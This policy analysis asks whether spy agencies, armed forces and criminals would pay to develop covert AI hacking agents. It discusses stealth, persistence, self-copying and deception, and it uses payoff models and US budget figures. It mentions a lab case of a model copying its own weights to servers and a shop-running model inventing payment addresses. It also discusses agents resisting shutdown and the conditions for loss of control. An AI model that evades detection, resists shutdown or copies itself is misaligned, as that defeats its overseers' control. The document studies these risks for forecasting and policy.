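# State, military and criminal demand for autonomous covert AI agents

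## What covert autonomous agents are and who might pay for them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Most people who pay for one want it to be open about what it does and to stop when they tell it to. A covert agent is one built or directed to act without being noticed by the people it affects. Spies, armed forces and criminals have obvious uses for covert agents, and some have already tried them. In 2025, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, a group that the AI company Anthropic tied to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets and automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation.

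Ordinary customers generally do not pay for software that hides, keeps access its owners want to revoke, or gathers resources for itself. These abilities may arrive late unless other buyers, such as intelligence services and extortion gangs, pay for them.

### Why it matters who pays

The answer bears on forecasts of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power against human wishes and keep it. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner disputes forecasts that treat AI ability as a single line rising past the human level. Models that got about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions right still struggled to tell whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice. Toner thinks this unevenness may well last, and wants more attention to the order in which abilities arrive.

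Commercial demand partly determines the order in which AI abilities develop. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe how AI companies buy practice tasks, let a model attempt each one many times, score the attempts (usually by machine) and adjust the model towards whatever scored well. One founder of a firm that sells such tasks said the companies look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". An ability that no customer will pay for and that is hard to grade should therefore develop later. The hopeful conclusion is that for some time AI will do a great deal of useful work, including safety research, while it still can't hide from its owners or survive a shutdown.

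Covert buyers would undercut the part of the argument about customers, but the argument has other weaknesses. *Don't treat AI's skillset as static* points out that models have picked up new skills quickly in recent years, and says the simplest extrapolation is that this will continue. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* expects developers to put off automating less lucrative work until they have automated AI research, and then to automate that work abruptly. If either is right, the lag is short whoever pays, and spending by spies makes little difference. Their spending matters most if skills transfer poorly from work that people pay for to work that they don't.

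The order of abilities would also matter little if the first dangerous AI could easily take over in any of a dozen ways. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* observes that classic analyses rely heavily on that assumption, and that an AI's choices become much more complicated without it.

The agent a spy agency wants also differs from the one an AI takeover would require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three conditions for a severe loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human intentions, and a deployment that gives the AI access and opportunity. A spy agency wants an agent that deceives the target and obeys the agency. The agency pays for capability and provides opportunity by sending the agent into other people's networks, but it has every reason not to pay for disobedience. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation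 for Beginners* makes the general point that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, that is, without any tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users.

### The abilities in question

Researchers have drawn up several lists of what an AI would need in order to escape human control, and the lists overlap a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) included hacking and the development of better AI. Its 2026 successor includes persuasion and theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want. Seven abilities matter most for covert work, and "takeover-relevant abilities" here means these:

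- Finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats hacking as a misaligned AI's way to computing power, money, information and control of automated infrastructure.
- Stealth, or acting without setting off alarms. *The AI risk repository* (2024) folds this into hacking skill itself, which it describes as gaining ongoing unauthorised access and working towards a goal while minimising the risk of detection.
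- Persistence. Security staff use the word for keeping access to a system after restarts, password changes or partial discovery. Writers on AI risk often mean that the AI itself keeps running when people try to shut it down. An agent could be good at one and hopeless at the other.
- Acquiring money and computing power, by theft, fraud or honest trade. (Honest trade has had its difficulties. Toner recounts how Anthropic's model Claude, put in charge of a small shop for the company's staff, sold metal objects at a loss and sometimes made up the address for payments.)
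- Self-copying. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that stand between an agent and rented cloud computers. In one laboratory study, however, a model did copy to new servers the files that researchers had presented as its own code and weights.
- Deception, which the same report defines as "behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others", including beliefs about the AI's own aims.
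- Long planning without supervision. The February verdict was that agents still lost track of longer tasks. But the report also put the growth in the length of task they could handle at a doubling every seven months since 2019, and ten months of that trend multiplies the length by about 2.7.

At least two of the seven have many legitimate buyers. Software companies pay for people and machines to find flaws in their own products, and Barber and Denain's interviewees say the training market is heading toward longer tasks. Covert demand is an open question mainly for the rest, and for flaw-finding when combined with them.

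### An intrusion from start to finish

Suppose an intruder wants an aircraft maker's engine designs. The intruder starts with reconnaissance, finding out which of the company's computers face the internet, what software they run, and who works there. The intruder can then get in by using a stolen password, tricking an employee into opening a false message, or exploiting a software flaw. The flaw may be a zero-day, which the vendor doesn't know about, or an N-day, which the vendor has disclosed but some customers haven't patched.

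The first machine an intruder breaks into rarely holds the designs, so the intruder has to search the rest of the network. Intruders make sure they can get back in after restarts and password changes, collect more passwords, gain administrator rights where possible, and move from one compromised machine to others in the same network (lateral movement). They do this on computers they have never seen, under whatever monitoring the company has. When they find the designs, they copy them out of the company's systems (exfiltration). A spy may then stay for months in case newer designs appear. The time from an intruder's entry until discovery or departure is called dwell time. An extortionist locks the files or threatens to publish them, and a saboteur breaks something.

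Analysts describe these stages with two standard frameworks, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026) draws on both. The Cyber Kill Chain lists the stages in order. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues 14 tactics that attackers use and the many techniques for each.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) sketches one design for an agent that plans an intrusion and then carries it out. A state sponsor types in an aim, such as disrupting another country's elections. An operations module draws up a plan, has a separate network module map the networks, and revises the plan as results come back. The code that joins such modules is an example of a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and splits work among several copies. A scaffold lets a model carry an intrusion from one stage to the next, rather than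 just answer questions about hacking. The paper claims that all that remained was to integrate existing parts. That looks optimistic for mid-2025, given that agents were still losing track of long tasks in February 2026.

### How much a person stays in control

With a human in the loop, a person approves each key action. For example, the agent finds a weak server at the aircraft maker, then waits for permission to break in. With a human on the loop, the agent breaks in without waiting for approval, while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the agent's actions or supervises it.

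These labels fit a single stage better than a whole operation, since an operator can leave reconnaissance entirely to the agent and still insist on approving the theft. Human control makes an operation harder to hide, because a person can only approve or stop an agent that reports back, and a defender might spot the traffic from each report. But unreliable agents need supervision. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that a model's habit of overstating its findings and inventing results has forced people to check its work, and counts this as an obstacle to fully autonomous operations. An operator may therefore keep a human in the loop because they don't trust the output, rather than because they are cautious about autonomy.

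### The buyers

Intelligence services steal secrets for governments. Military cyber units, such as US Cyber Command, defend their own side's networks and prepare to disrupt an enemy's. Both hire contractors, who build tools and sometimes run operations. Spyware firms, the best known of which is Israel's NSO Group, sell governments tools for breaking into phones. Criminal groups steal or extort money, or sell access to hacked systems to others who do.

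Just Security says that states and other attackers have "powerful incentives" to push towards highly autonomous agents for hacking. These incentives don't show that anyone is buying such agents yet, and there are reasons to expect both quick and slow adoption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, but they make an exception for military AI. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, cites the extent of Claude's use in military operations as evidence that armed forces are not following the pattern of private business. Toner points out that military AI faces adversaries with a strong motive to make it fail, and that outsiders can still trick agents with planted instructions, which should slow military adoption. An intruder's agent is highly vulnerable to such tricks because most of what it reads inside the target comes from machines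 that the victim owns.

### Three things that "demand" can mean

An attacker can create demand for AI by using a model that already exists. They can buy a cheap subscription, steal an API key (the secret code that lets software use a paid model and bills the key's owner), or download an open-weight model, whose files are public, and run it with no developer watching. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and found that 80 percent had used Claude Code, the same product that programmers buy. Such misuse shows which existing abilities attackers find useful, but it doesn't create new ones. It also gives the developer little reason to add any, since Anthropic closes these accounts when it finds them.

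A buyer can go further by paying for a scaffold, which leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged but lets the system do things the bare model can't, such as keeping track of an intrusion across several networks at once. Guru and colleagues expect scaffolds to separate the most dangerous attackers from the rest, because the individual techniques are becoming common. A scaffold is only software, so its owner can sell it and a rival can steal it. A better model may also make it unnecessary.

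The most direct answer to the claim that abilities without buyers will lag would be to pay to train them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the open-market price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much, and one estimate puts the computing at about $2,400 per task. A thousand tasks at $2,000 each, on exclusive terms, would then cost $8–10 million, plus $2.4 million for computing. This very rough sum leaves out staff, a model whose weights the buyer can alter, and practice environments, where a good replica of one complex product such as the office chat program Slack can cost around $300,000. A large intelligence service could still afford it, but a criminal gang would more likely use whatever model it can rent or steal.

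Scoring stealth is a separate problem. A grader can easily check whether an agent reached a file in a mock network without tripping a known alarm, but would find it much harder to check whether the agent would go unnoticed by skilled analysts for a year. Toner expects AI to stay weak at slow, hard-to-verify tasks like this. An agency that trained such a model would also keep it secret. Other AI systems would gain the ability only if the model leaked, or if the agency had paid a commercial developer that then used the same training in its general products.

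### What evidence can show about secret buyers

None of these buyers advertises, but published budgets and contracts show what some governments intend to buy, often under vague titles. These records don't cover classified programmes or criminals. Military rules and officials' statements show how much autonomy a government says it allows.

Case reports come closest to showing what the agent did and what people did, but they cover only intruders who were caught, often by the company whose model they were using. Counts across many attackers have the same problem. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because they had enough detail about each one's activity, so an attacker running an open-weight model on private machines could not be in the sample. They found that the share of riskier attackers grew over the year, but say better detection may explain part of the growth.

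Controlled tests show what models can do, regardless of who pays for them. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated none of them highly on how well the results would carry over to real use. They called the evidence on self-copying "speculative" because the only two studies had conflicting results. They suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically enough. Attackers don't share these ethical limits, so the intrusions that are discovered can provide evidence about these abilities that laboratory tests cannot.

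## What espionage, extortion and military operations would each reward in an agent

Secret buyers don't publish their requirements, but much can be inferred from how each buyer benefits from an intrusion. A spy gains something every day the intrusion lasts. An extortionist needs only enough time to finish the theft, and a military unit may gain nothing until a war starts. Each would lose a different amount if the intrusion were discovered, so each should pay a different price for an agent that is harder to find.

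### What a lower chance of discovery is worth

Let d be the chance that defenders discover an intruder on any given day. If d stays constant, the chance of lasting t days is (1 − d)^t, which is close to exp(−dt) when d is small, and the average stay is about 1/d days. Now suppose a better agent cuts d from 0.02 to 0.01. (These numbers, like the dollar figures further on, are illustrative.)

- Espionage pays every day. If a day's access is worth v, the expected total is v/d. The average stay goes from 50 days to 100, and the value doubles.
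- Fast theft pays once, after t days, so discovery multiplies its value by exp(−dt). For a three-hour theft t is 0.125, and the better agent adds about 0.1 percent.
- Access planted for a future conflict pays only if it survives to day D, which multiplies its value by exp(−dD). With D at 365, the chance of survival rises from 0.07 percent to 2.6 percent, or about 38 times.

A thief who needs only three hours gains almost nothing from stealth. Even if the discovery rate rose from 0.02 to 2 a day, the theft would finish before discovery 78 percent of the time. Slower thieves gain more from stealth, but they gain even more from speed. If a theft takes 30 days and the discovery rate is 0.02 a day, halving that rate raises the theft's value by 35 percent, while finishing in three hours raises it by 82 percent. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) fit this pattern.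 An espionage group with links to Russia had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it, whereas some extortionists went from first access to bulk theft in hours.

The doubling for espionage assumes that each day's access is worth as much as the last. That is about right for a minister's email, where new messages keep arriving. Access to an archive of engine designs loses value over time, because the agent can take the best files first. If the value of what remains shrinks by a tenth each day, the stealthier agent adds less than 10 percent, and the spy's interest in stealth becomes more like a thief's. Copying more each day can also raise d, the daily chance of detection, and an agent that copies twice as much a day but lasts half as long collects no more in total.

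The 38-fold gain is even more sensitive to its assumptions. It requires a known date, such as that of a scheduled invasion. If war could break out on any day, with an average wait of 365 days, the chance that the access survives until then is 1/(1 + 365d). The better agent raises this from 12 to 22 percent, which is less than double, because even badly hidden access often survives a short wait. A planner could also make up for poor stealth by using more footholds. An even chance that at least one lasts the year takes about 26 footholds at a d of 0.01 and about 1,000 at 0.02. These figures assume that the footholds are independent, but in practice defenders who find one will look for the others.

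### Waiting, and coming back

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled the choice between acting and waiting long before anyone had AI agents to sell. Their attacker holds one way into a target and decides each year whether to use it. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker leaves it alone (a narrower meaning than the usual one). The attacker knows what is at stake this year but only the odds for later years, and acts when the stakes reach some threshold. Let p be the chance that they reach it, G their average size when they do, and w the discount on a year's delay. The way in is then worth

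V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

and the attacker picks the threshold that makes V largest. In the paper's example the stakes are the roll of a die, w is 0.9 and P is 0.8. Raising S from 0.1 to 0.8 lifts the best value from 4.29 to 12.50 and lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, so an attacker who expects to get away with it should act at every opportunity. A higher P makes waiting safer and raises the threshold.

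Criminals who exploit stolen card details face much the same stakes every year, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that they should use a way in immediately and keep using it until it stops working. For states, a few rare events matter far more than ordinary ones, which favours waiting for them. As a benchmark for S, Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days for attacks that use zero-days. In the simpler model above, that would mean a d of about 0.003 and a 31 percent chance of lasting a year. Attackers with zero-days were therefore already lasting much longer than the agents in the example.

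The distinction between S and P also separates two kinds of agent. A spy needs one that can copy files without being noticed, while a war planner can settle for something that sits unnoticed for years and does nothing. A small dormant program with no AI may do that better, so war planners could want a great deal of stealth and still create little demand for stealthy AI.

AI agents may also reduce the need for states to plant access in advance. States break into critical infrastructure in peacetime partly because intrusions take so long to prepare, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025). Some analysts blame a lack of preparation time for how limited Russia's cyberattacks were during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An agent that could do the whole job in days would let a state wait until it needed the access, but a single slow stage would keep the entire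 operation slow.

Faster discovery of flaws would also make a quick, skilled agent more valuable. Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for flaws, rediscovery makes each one less likely to last, so its owner should use it sooner. AI searches should have the same effect, which would make a stockpile of flaws less valuable.

None of this reduces a spy's need for long stays, and Lohn expects states to keep wanting them for intelligence. During a long stay, an AI agent can call a large model on a remote server, at the risk that someone notices the traffic, or run a smaller, less capable model on the victim's own machines, where defenders might notice the load. Espionage should therefore reward small models that can work alone, whereas a thief who leaves within hours can use the best remote model available.

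Under the formula v/d, discovery ends the operation, but intruders often come back. Security researchers study this with FlipIt, a game that van Dijk and colleagues introduced. *QFlip* (2019) describes it as a contest between two players for a resource, in which neither immediately sees the other's moves. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) applies the game to advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that pursue the same target for a long time. In the periodic version, each side retakes control at fixed intervals, and every move uses resources. Suppose the defender clears out intruders every 30 days and the attacker breaks back in every 10. On average, the defender's move comes halfway through one of the attacker's 10-day intervals, so the defender holds the system for 5 days in every 30 and the attacker holds it five-sixths of the time. If an AI agent reduces the resources each return takes, the attacker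 can return more often and needs less stealth.

Axelrod and Iliev saw something similar in Chinese espionage. Defenders often discovered it, but it continued because many targets hadn't installed patches for known flaws. Spies should therefore value stealth most against well-defended targets. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with an economic model in which attackers' AI both raises the chance of a breach directly and weakens the victim's defences. In the model, the more defences a victim has, the more an attacker gains from investing further in AI. If that is right, better security would increase the demand for evasion, although the model assumes that attackers' AI can erode defences.

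### Cheap attempts and small victims

Criminals also have to pay for labour, and AI changes that cost much more. For example, a target with a 2 percent chance of yielding $10,000 is worth $200 on average, so an attacker who would have to spend $1,000 on skilled human work will leave it alone. If an AI agent can do the job for $45, including some human review, the attacker makes $155 on average and looks for more targets like it.

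At these prices, a criminal gains more by adding targets than by adding skill. Doubling the success rate to 4 percent would be worth another $200 a target, but a few hours of an expert's time would cost more than that. Another target costs only $45. The remaining human review then becomes the bottleneck, because a thousand targets at half an hour each would take one person about three months. So a criminal should pay for an agent that needs no checking well before paying for one that hides.

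Prices also determine how good a defence has to be. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack pays only if b(1 − p) > c, where b is the benefit of success, p the chance that the defender detects and blocks the attack, and c its cost. For a $10,000 prize, the defender must stop 90 percent of attacks that cost $1,000, but more than 99.5 percent of attacks that cost $45. Defenders can also raise the attacker's costs, and *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes judging decoy systems partly by how much they do so. In the example, a decoy that wasted more than $155 of AI use per target would wipe out the profit.

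*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes much of the case that AI could make small victims worth attacking. In its model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to use it. Attackers have had to choose between generic attacks on millions of people and months of effort against a single target, such as a bank. A program with 10,000 users may be easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers had little reason to bother with it. Cheap AI could make such programs worth attacking. It could also read each victim's messages and choose the most damaging thing to threaten them with, which would cost too much to do by hand for thousands of people.

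The same paper argues that an AI's mistakes hardly matter to such an attacker. If 10 percent of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10 percent of the value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) says that even low success rates remain viable at scale, particularly as AI gets cheaper. This holds only if the attacker loses nothing from a failure beyond the resources spent on the attempt. Lohn notes that more attempts give defenders more chances to discover an attacker, trace the attacks back and disrupt the machines behind them. A spy with one irreplaceable target can't accept a 98 percent failure rate.

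Spies and criminals are therefore likely to want different kinds of help from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) lists three: a better chance of success, more attacks, and the ability to reach better-defended targets. Criminals have most to gain from launching more attacks, while spies have most to gain from succeeding more often and reaching better-defended targets.

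### What the attempts cost

In 2025 many of these attacks weren't yet profitable. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model reported 54 flaws, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of which were serious. The AI use cost $270, which the team considered too much for flaws in such obscure software. Searching half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron for passwords cost $60 to $100 with the cheaper AI models and $1.50 with conventional software, though AI found about twice as many. But prices were falling fast. GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at about a hundredth of the price.

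The paper also predicted that states would gain little, because they already had skilled people and the models of the time were worse than experts. That prediction now looks wrong, since the Russia-linked group in Anthropic's report used AI at every stage of its operations.

More recent cost figures are lower. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype whose AI use cost about $0.70 per run. At the time, ransom payments averaged more than $2 million, and gangs preferred a few prominent targets to many small ones. The paper predicts that automation will make small targets worth extorting. However, the $0.70 covers only the AI, and someone still has to collect and launder the money.

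*CyberChainBench* (2026) tested agents on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold and move money, so a successful attack yields money almost directly. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6 percent at exploiting past flaws, at $0.37 a case. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 percent at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2 percent at $14.92. A thief working through thousands of contracts might reasonably accept DeepSeek's lower score for its lower price. DeepSeek's attacks made $44.7 million in simulated profits. Some of the flaws predated the models' training, which may have raised their scores. Opus 4.7 scored 44.9 percent on older flaws and 38.8 percent on newer ones.

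### Why cheap attacks may still lose money

An attacker who can make attempts cheaply must still find profitable victims. According to Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), an attacker must average the gains over failures as well as successes, and must count the cost of finding suitable victims. With a $10,000 prize, the human attacker in the example needs one target in 10 to pay off, and the AI attacker needs one in 222. If only one person in 10,000 is a profitable target, then by Herley's formula the human attacker must find a visible sign that is 1,000 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. The AI attacker needs a sign that is 45 times as common, which is much easier but still demanding. For comparison, Herley notes that after decades of work on mammograms, a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without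 it. An attacker can be choosier, but will then miss most of the profitable victims.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* uses the same reasoning to explain why most people escape harm despite poor security. Attacks that need individual effort are profitable only against people whose wealth is unusually large and visible. An agent that could cheaply work out who is worth attacking might be more valuable to a criminal than one that is better at breaking in.

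Herley also stresses that a thief who gains access still has to turn it into money. A botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves depend on "mules", people who pass the money on in a form the bank can't recall. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. If mules and launderers took 80 percent of the stolen money in the worked example, a target would be worth $40 and the $45 attack would lose money.

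Evidence from criminals supports this caution. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found no market up to January 2026 for agents that would set up servers, manage botnets or cash out. Forum users mostly used AI in schemes that already relied on volume, such as spam blogs, hastily written ebooks and romance fraud. AI coding tools helped beginners little because they could already use ready-made scripts.

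Each attempt at these schemes also earned less as more people automated the same trick, and some romance fraudsters went back to personal attention because victims had grown suspicious of chatbots. The $45 attack would likewise become unprofitable if competition or a shortage of new victims pushed the prize below $2,250.

After January 2026, many more criminals on the forums used Claude for ordinary programming, and agents began to appear, mostly for dull administrative work and running bots. The price of criminal coding work fell. But Hughes and colleagues studied the low end of the trade and excluded states and serious organised crime, and a gang with a profitable agent would have little reason to advertise it to rivals.

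They did find demand for one kind of stealth. People who run networks of fake accounts were using AI to make automated activity look human, so that social media companies wouldn't ban the accounts. A fake account earns a little every day until the company closes it, so its value follows the spy's formula, v/d. The same formula applies to a botnet whose owner rents it out. Lohn's view that criminals often have little need for persistence fits extortion well, but not these businesses.

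Criminal demand still seems unlikely to lead to many new abilities. Hughes and colleagues describe an underground that has no research funding, adapts legitimate products and seldom invents anything. States have the money to develop new abilities themselves.

### Which abilities each buyer should pay for

The table lists the predictions that follow from these payoffs and costs. Its ratings are rough judgements of what each buyer would gain, not measurements of spending.

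| Ability | Espionage | Fast theft and extortion | Access for a future conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | High, especially against well-defended targets | High, but easy flaws in many targets will do | High, and higher if it removes the need to plant access early |
| Stealth | High while the agent works | Low | High, but mostly while nothing happens |
| Keeping access to the victim's systems | High | Low, except for botnets and fake accounts | High |
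| Deceiving victims | High | High | Moderate |
| Long work without supervision | High where contact could expose the agent | High, because it saves labour | Low until the conflict starts |
| Acquiring money and computing power | Low, since the state pays | High, since money is the aim | Low |
| Copying itself to other machines | Low, since large model files are conspicuous | Moderate, if it saves on hosting | Moderate, as a source of spare footholds |
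| Resisting or deceiving its own operator | None | None | None |

No buyer clearly wants an agent that resists its operator, hides its aims from the operator or gathers resources for itself. A thief, for example, gains nothing from an agent that keeps the loot. Uncontrolled self-copying also has little appeal, because every extra copy is one more thing for defenders to find. Buyers also have reasons to fear losing control of an agent, and Lohn expects people to want some authority over even superhuman ones.

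Of the three, espionage comes closest to rewarding an agent that resists shutdown. Since each report to the operator risks exposure, a spy agency might pay for an agent that works for weeks without contact, and would then have no quick way to stop it. The agent would also need to ignore orders from the victim, who might plant false instructions or take over the agency's channel. But an agent built to refuse shutdown orders from anyone except the agency would also refuse a genuine order that it failed to recognise.

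## What budgets and contracts show governments are buying

If armed forces and intelligence services want agents that hide and work for weeks unsupervised, their purchases should show some sign of it. Most of the public evidence is American, because the US armed forces must ask Congress for money and explain what it is for. Their budget requests for AI in hacking are growing fast from a low base. Officials mostly say the money will let them run more operations with the people they have, and they rarely mention stealth.

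### Cyber Command's AI budget

Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* reports that US Cyber Command asked Congress for $5 million for AI in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The command's planned AI funding then falls to $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030.

Cyber Command was working on AI before it had a dedicated budget for it, so the jump in that budget is less dramatic than it looks. The command set up an AI task force in 2024 and has described a five-year plan that started with more than 60 pilot projects. The first $5 million was existing money that the command moved from its operating budget to its research budget, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

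The Pentagon's published list of research programmes, the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), doesn't show the $138 million separately. (The Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense.) The money makes up about 8 percent of Cyber Command's $1.78 billion research request. Another $1.3 billion or so of that request goes to a line called Cyber Operations Technology Support, which covers cyber weapons and tools, according to HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support*, an entry in a database of government spending. The command could develop an agent for breaking into networks under that heading without the word "AI" appearing in the title. A law passed in July 2025 added $837 million to the command's research funds for 2026, nearly doubling them, and the list doesn't show how much of that was for AI.

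So the $138 million is a poor measure of what Cyber Command spends on AI for hacking. It leaves some of that spending out, and it includes a good deal that has nothing to do with hacking anyone. The command gave Congress four purposes for the money:

| Purpose | Planned work | Bearing on covert agents |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and reconnaissance | Sort large datasets faster, track adversaries' activity, support reconnaissance | Helps people choose targets and prepare an intrusion |
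| Offensive operations | Develop targets, automate planning, work out how parts of a mission depend on each other | Closest to long planning, but as an aid to human operators |
| Defensive operations | Analyse malware and intelligence faster, standardise reports | Little |
| Shared foundations | Check that AI works as intended, train models and staff, put generative AI and agent software into operational use | Could pay for scaffolds, or for training a model |

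The offensive part is mainly about volume. The command wants to raise "operational throughput" and shorten the time it takes to pick and study targets. This reasoning is closer to that of a criminal saving on labour than to that of a spy protecting a single foothold. Breaking Defense's account of the four purposes does not mention avoiding detection, keeping access or working out of contact with an operator.

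"Model training" is the item most relevant to whether covert demand creates new abilities. It might mean teaching a model to break into networks or adjusting one to summarise intelligence reports. In an interview for Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then the command's chief AI officer, began an answer about the danger to civilian systems with "If we train a model to go hack an entire country". He was speaking hypothetically, but the remark suggests that the command has at least thought about training models for attack.

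Much of the rest is the ordinary cost of adopting AI. In 2027 the command wants to copy its AI task force across the organisation, give staff access to language models at several levels of secrecy, and add AI to their training. One-off work like this would explain why the planned budget falls by 60 percent between 2028 and 2029. The command may also expect to pay for finished tools from other budgets. Either way, the figures don't look like those of a long research programme to invent something no company sells.

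Lieutenant General William Hartman, Cyber Command's acting commander, told senators in January 2026 that the command was adapting proven commercial AI for military use, and building classified tools itself "when required". Hartman's reason was that no single government body could match the pace of the commercial AI industry (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan*, 2026). Hartman said the command was already using AI to detect threats, automate defence, help with planning and targeting, and reduce analysts' workload.

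A shortage of capacity explains the emphasis on volume. Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, reported that Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that commanders asked for far more cyber operations than the force could deliver. Sutton wants to use these operations to deny an enemy its data before a physical attack, or as an option short of armed conflict. Such operations need to stay hidden only until they take effect. President Trump, for example, said a cyberattack cut the power during the US operation to seize Venezuela's president, though experts told Otto's publication, CyberScoop, that the visible physical attacks alone could explain the power cuts. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials have also previewed a Pentagon cyber strategy that stresses offensive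 operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

Cyber Command may get the $138 million late or not at all. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported that Congress still hadn't settled the 2027 defence budget by 23 November 2026. The Pentagon was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). Such laws usually hold programmes at the previous year's funding, which was tiny for this programme. But the command's whole research request is in the ordinary annual budget, which Congress nearly always passes eventually, while most of the much larger request for autonomous warfare is outside that budget.

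### The $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before. The 2027 request is almost 400 times what Cyber Command requested for AI. The group's name alone doesn't show that the money would go to every kind of autonomous agent.

Nearly all of the $54.6 billion appears to be for drones. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including buying, running and maintaining the machines and training people to use them. The group exists to help the Pentagon mass-produce unmanned systems quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) counts the whole $54.6 billion as part of the request for drones and defences against them. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that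 officials briefing reporters put the total for the same purposes at more than $70 billion.

The official's description also includes "enabling capabilities", which is vague enough to cover some software. One percent of the budget would be $546 million, about four times what Cyber Command wants for AI. There is no public sign that the group plans to spend anything like that on hacking agents, but the published description is broad enough to allow it.

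Drones and covert software agents both need to work without supervision. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone has to finish its task alone. But finding a vehicle from the air takes very different skills from moving through an unfamiliar computer network, so the drone budget is weak evidence of how soon anyone will have an agent that can move through such a network.

Congress is also unlikely to provide most of the money. The published budget puts only $1 billion of the request in the annual defence bill. The other $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by simple majority. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) reports that by August 2026 none of the three congressional committees that had released defence bills had included any of the Pentagon's $350 billion reconciliation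 request. Republicans were working on a reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions and meet other needs arising from the war with Iran. In November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, as Beinart reported.

The objections came from Republicans too. In April Ken Calvert, the Republican chair of the House defence appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the regular budget or a supplemental request, according to the Congressional Research Service. In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee published its own draft bill, which Lawrence (2026) covers in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill,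 2027*, the committee complains that one-time money makes long-term plans unstable, and that the Pentagon had committed only half the money from the July 2025 law almost a year after Congress passed it.

The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the group, more than four times the group's 2026 budget but less than a fiftieth of the $54.6 billion requested. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also backed a bill that would permit a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems. Autonomy therefore has enough bipartisan support to survive in committee, but the $54.6 billion is what the administration wanted in April, mostly for drones.

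### Twenty, a company that sells offence

Twenty, an American startup founded in 2024 by former military hackers and security professionals, is the clearest example of a business built on this demand. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) reports that Twenty aims to help military hackers automate and speed up break-ins, and that it signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million in the summer of 2025.

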